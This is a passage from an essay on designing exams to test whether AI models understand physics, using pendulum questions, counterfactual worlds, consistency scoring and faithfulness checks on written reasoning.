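Another approach is to mark the working, as mathematics teachers do. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking two properties of a model's written steps. The steps are valid if each one is correct and they fit together. They are faithful if they reflect what the model relied on to reach its answer. To test faithfulness, an examiner can change a number in the middle of the working and see whether the final answer changes as it should. If it stays the same, the model probably didn't rely on the working.

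For validity, Nwadike and colleagues suggest reporting both the average share of valid steps and the share of solutions in which every step is valid. The two can differ a lot. If each step has a 95% chance of being valid and errors are independent, only about 60% of ten-step solutions will be free of errors (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

Examiners can also apply this to open-ended questions. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave six models 220 questions, such as what would have happened if people had never widely adopted smartphones. One score measures how many of the causal links in an answer hold up, and another measures how well the answer covers what the question requires. GPT-5.5 did best, averaging about 65%. Qwen3-Max beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro on causal links, 58% to 56%, but lost on coverage, 46% to 54%. However, the causal-link score is based on whether the answer states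 each link clearly, so a clear but false claim about the world could pass.

Anyone who marks the process must decide what the test is for. In one trial from *PhysMent* (2026), a model had to find the period of a two-metre pendulum using a simulator. It failed to set the pendulum swinging, gave up and used the textbook formula. Its answer, 2.843 seconds, was close enough to the correct 2.837. *PhysMent* counts this as a failure because the model abandoned the experiment. That is fair in a test of experimental skill, but using the formula is no evidence that the model misunderstands pendulums.

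### An exam on the pendulum

The pendulum is a convenient subject because one short formula covers most of it:

T = 2π√(L/g)

- **T** is the period in seconds.
- **L** is the length in metres.
- **g** is the strength of gravity, about 9.81 on Earth and 1.62 on the Moon.

The table gives one question of each type and an account of understanding that supports asking it.

| Type | Question | Good answer | Account it serves |
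|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is the formula for the period? | T = 2π√(L/g) | Kelp: knowing more of the facts |
| Application | What is the period of a 1-metre pendulum? | About 2.0 seconds | Baumberger: being able to use a theory |
| Counterfactual | What would it be on the Moon? | About 4.9 seconds | Kuorikoski and Ylikoski: correct what-if answers |
| Limits | What if the pendulum swings out to 90° on each side? | The period is longer, about 2.4 seconds, and the formula no longer works | De Regt: seeing the direction of a change without calculating |
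| Explanation | Why does a pendulum four times as long take only twice as long? | At the same angle it speeds up at the same rate but has four times as far to go, and the time grows with the square root of the distance | Strevens and Khalifa: grasping a correct explanation |
| Finding the error | "Gravity pulls harder on a heavier weight, so it speeds up more and swings faster." What is wrong? | A heavier weight also needs more force to speed up, and the two effects cancel | Hills: following somebody else's reasoning |

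The question about limits also fits Strevens's view of simplified models. The formula assumes small swings, and a person who understands it knows when that assumption starts to matter. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) includes a comparison of swings of 15° and 30°, where the larger swing should take only 1.3% longer. In *Lessons from pendulums* (2025), students measure whether the period differs between 10° and 20° before they learn the formula. The difference is about 0.6%, or roughly a hundredth of a second for a one-metre pendulum. A student who had memorised that the size of the swing doesn't matter would have no reason to look for such a small difference.

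The answers to all six questions are in countless textbooks, which is a serious weakness. Changing the numbers helps a little, but a model can put new numbers into an old formula. Changing the laws of physics is a harder test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes events in invented worlds and has models work out the rules, state them precisely, predict new cases and then look for mistakes in their own work. In one world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. An examiner could ask what a pendulum would do there. It would sink to its lowest point and stop, because nothing pulls it sideways at the bottom and things in that world move only while pushed or pulled. Answering requires recognizing that an ordinary pendulum keeps swinging because its motion carries it past the bottom.

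Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models passed six of 15 runs in the world just described and none of 15 in a more complicated one. In the complicated world, they almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to using ordinary physics. They would do well on de Regt's check and badly on a test of precise what-if answers, so an examiner should score direction and size separately.

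An unusual question can still be easy. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) includes a multiple-choice question about a pendulum in free fall, which would move in a circle at constant speed. Both Gemini models in the study got it right every time. Across the whole test, models that made mistakes tended to keep choosing the same wrong option, often not the one students most commonly chose. This supports the earlier worry about exams built around people's mistakes, and is a reason to use open questions as well.

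### Why consistency needs its own score

Suppose a mechanics exam covers ten concepts, one of which is the pendulum, and asks five types of question about each, leaving out recall. A model gets eight out of ten right for every type. Its average is 80%, but the number of concepts on which it gets all five questions right depends on where its ten mistakes fall:

| Where the mistakes fall | Concepts with all five answers right |
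|---|---|
| All on the same two concepts | 8 of 10 |
| Independently of one another | About 3 of 10 |
| One on each concept | 0 of 10 |

If the model is right on 80% of concepts for each of the five types, the share of concepts it gets right on all five can't exceed 80%. The share can be as low as 0%, because if each type's mistakes fall on a different 20% of the concepts, every concept has a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the share is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

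No average of the five scores can distinguish these cases, although they call for different responses. The first model lacks two concepts, and a teacher who knew which ones could avoid using it for them. The last model has a gap in every concept, like the one GPT-4o showed when it could define a rhyme scheme but not follow it.

A low share can also come from careless slips. A model that understood all ten concepts but slipped on 5% of questions would, on average, get all five questions right for only 77% of the concepts. The examiner should therefore ask two or three versions of each question, since an error caused by a real gap will recur and a careless one probably won't.

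Contradictions between a model's answers are also worth counting separately from its errors. A model that always says heavier pendulums swing faster is wrong but consistent. Another might correctly explain why mass makes no difference, then predict that the heavier of two pendulums will swing faster. Kvanvig and Elgin would see a failure of coherence only in the second model.

### What examiners can do now

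The examples suggest six requirements for a test of understanding in one subject:

| Requirement | For the pendulum | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar items | A world with different laws of motion | Yes, if the questions stay private |
| Several types of question for each concept | The six types above | Yes, but explanations are hard to mark |
| A score for consistency | Share of concepts with every type right | Yes, from the same answers |
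| Recognised ignorance | The period on a planet of unknown gravity | Yes |
| Stated conditions of use | Whether the model has a calculator or simulator | Yes |
| Internal evidence | Whether changing the model's internal representation of gravity changes its answer | Only for some models and tasks |

Marking explanations is the main practical difficulty. Zhang used two language models as judges and sent runs to a person when the judges disagreed on more than a quarter of their verdicts. Judges that were reliable for one invented world were not always reliable for another, so it would be sensible to have physicists check a sample of the marks in every new subject. Rating each question's demands, as ADeLe does, could also help show whether a model failed the Moon question because of its physics or its arithmetic.

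Questions without enough information test whether a model indicates that it can't answer. Detecting its own mistakes seems to be a separate problem. In Zhang's study, when a run contained an error, the model's review of its own work wrongly reported no errors at least two-thirds of the time. Examiners could measure this by returning a model's answers to it and asking which are wrong.

The test conditions matter because Kuorikoski and Ylikoski treat a person and their tools as one system, which may understand more than the person alone. A model with a simulator may therefore deserve a different score from the same model without one. Nwadike and colleagues also want evaluators to report how much text a model may write before answering. The results should also state the intended role, since passing a test on operating pendulum clocks doesn't show that a model can design them.

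Internal evidence is the hardest to get. Companies don't let outsiders examine the internals of many of the strongest models, and even their own researchers can trace only some of what happens inside. Changing a step in the model's written working is a partial substitute that doesn't require access to the internals.

### Does the test measure only performance?

One could object that even this exam measures only what a model does, while understanding depends on what happens inside it. Barman and colleagues reply that teachers judge students by their answers, not by inspecting their brains, and that we should judge machines the same way. In their paper on compression, Queloz and Beckmann mention two philosophers who go at least as far. Robert Brandom holds that understanding is simply practical mastery, and Philipp Koralus holds that competence is the part of understanding worth caring about.

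Queloz and Beckmann disagree, saying that competence is a property of behaviour, while understanding is a property of how a mind is organised. They think people developed the concept of understanding because we usually see only a small part of what someone can do, often in easy conditions. Signs of a well-organised mind help us guess how that person will cope in other situations, including harder ones.

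Kuorikoski and Ylikoski consider the related possibility that a completely mistaken model of something might give the right what-if answers by accident. They reply that a model that supports correct inferences must represent some part of the thing correctly. They grant that a purely accidental success is logically possible but know of no examples. The film-review classifier that relied on actors' names comes close, but it was exposed by swapping the names, which is also a behavioural test. An examiner who asks a wide range of questions can therefore detect many accidental successes, but only the ones they think to look for.

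The objection has little force in conditions that the exam covered, as with the blood tests that doctors trust. If a model gives correct periods for pendulums from ten centimetres to ten metres long, we can trust its answer for two metres without looking inside it. Those results are much weaker evidence that it will be right about a pendulum in a falling lift, where it would help to know whether the model works out the forces or only applies the formula.
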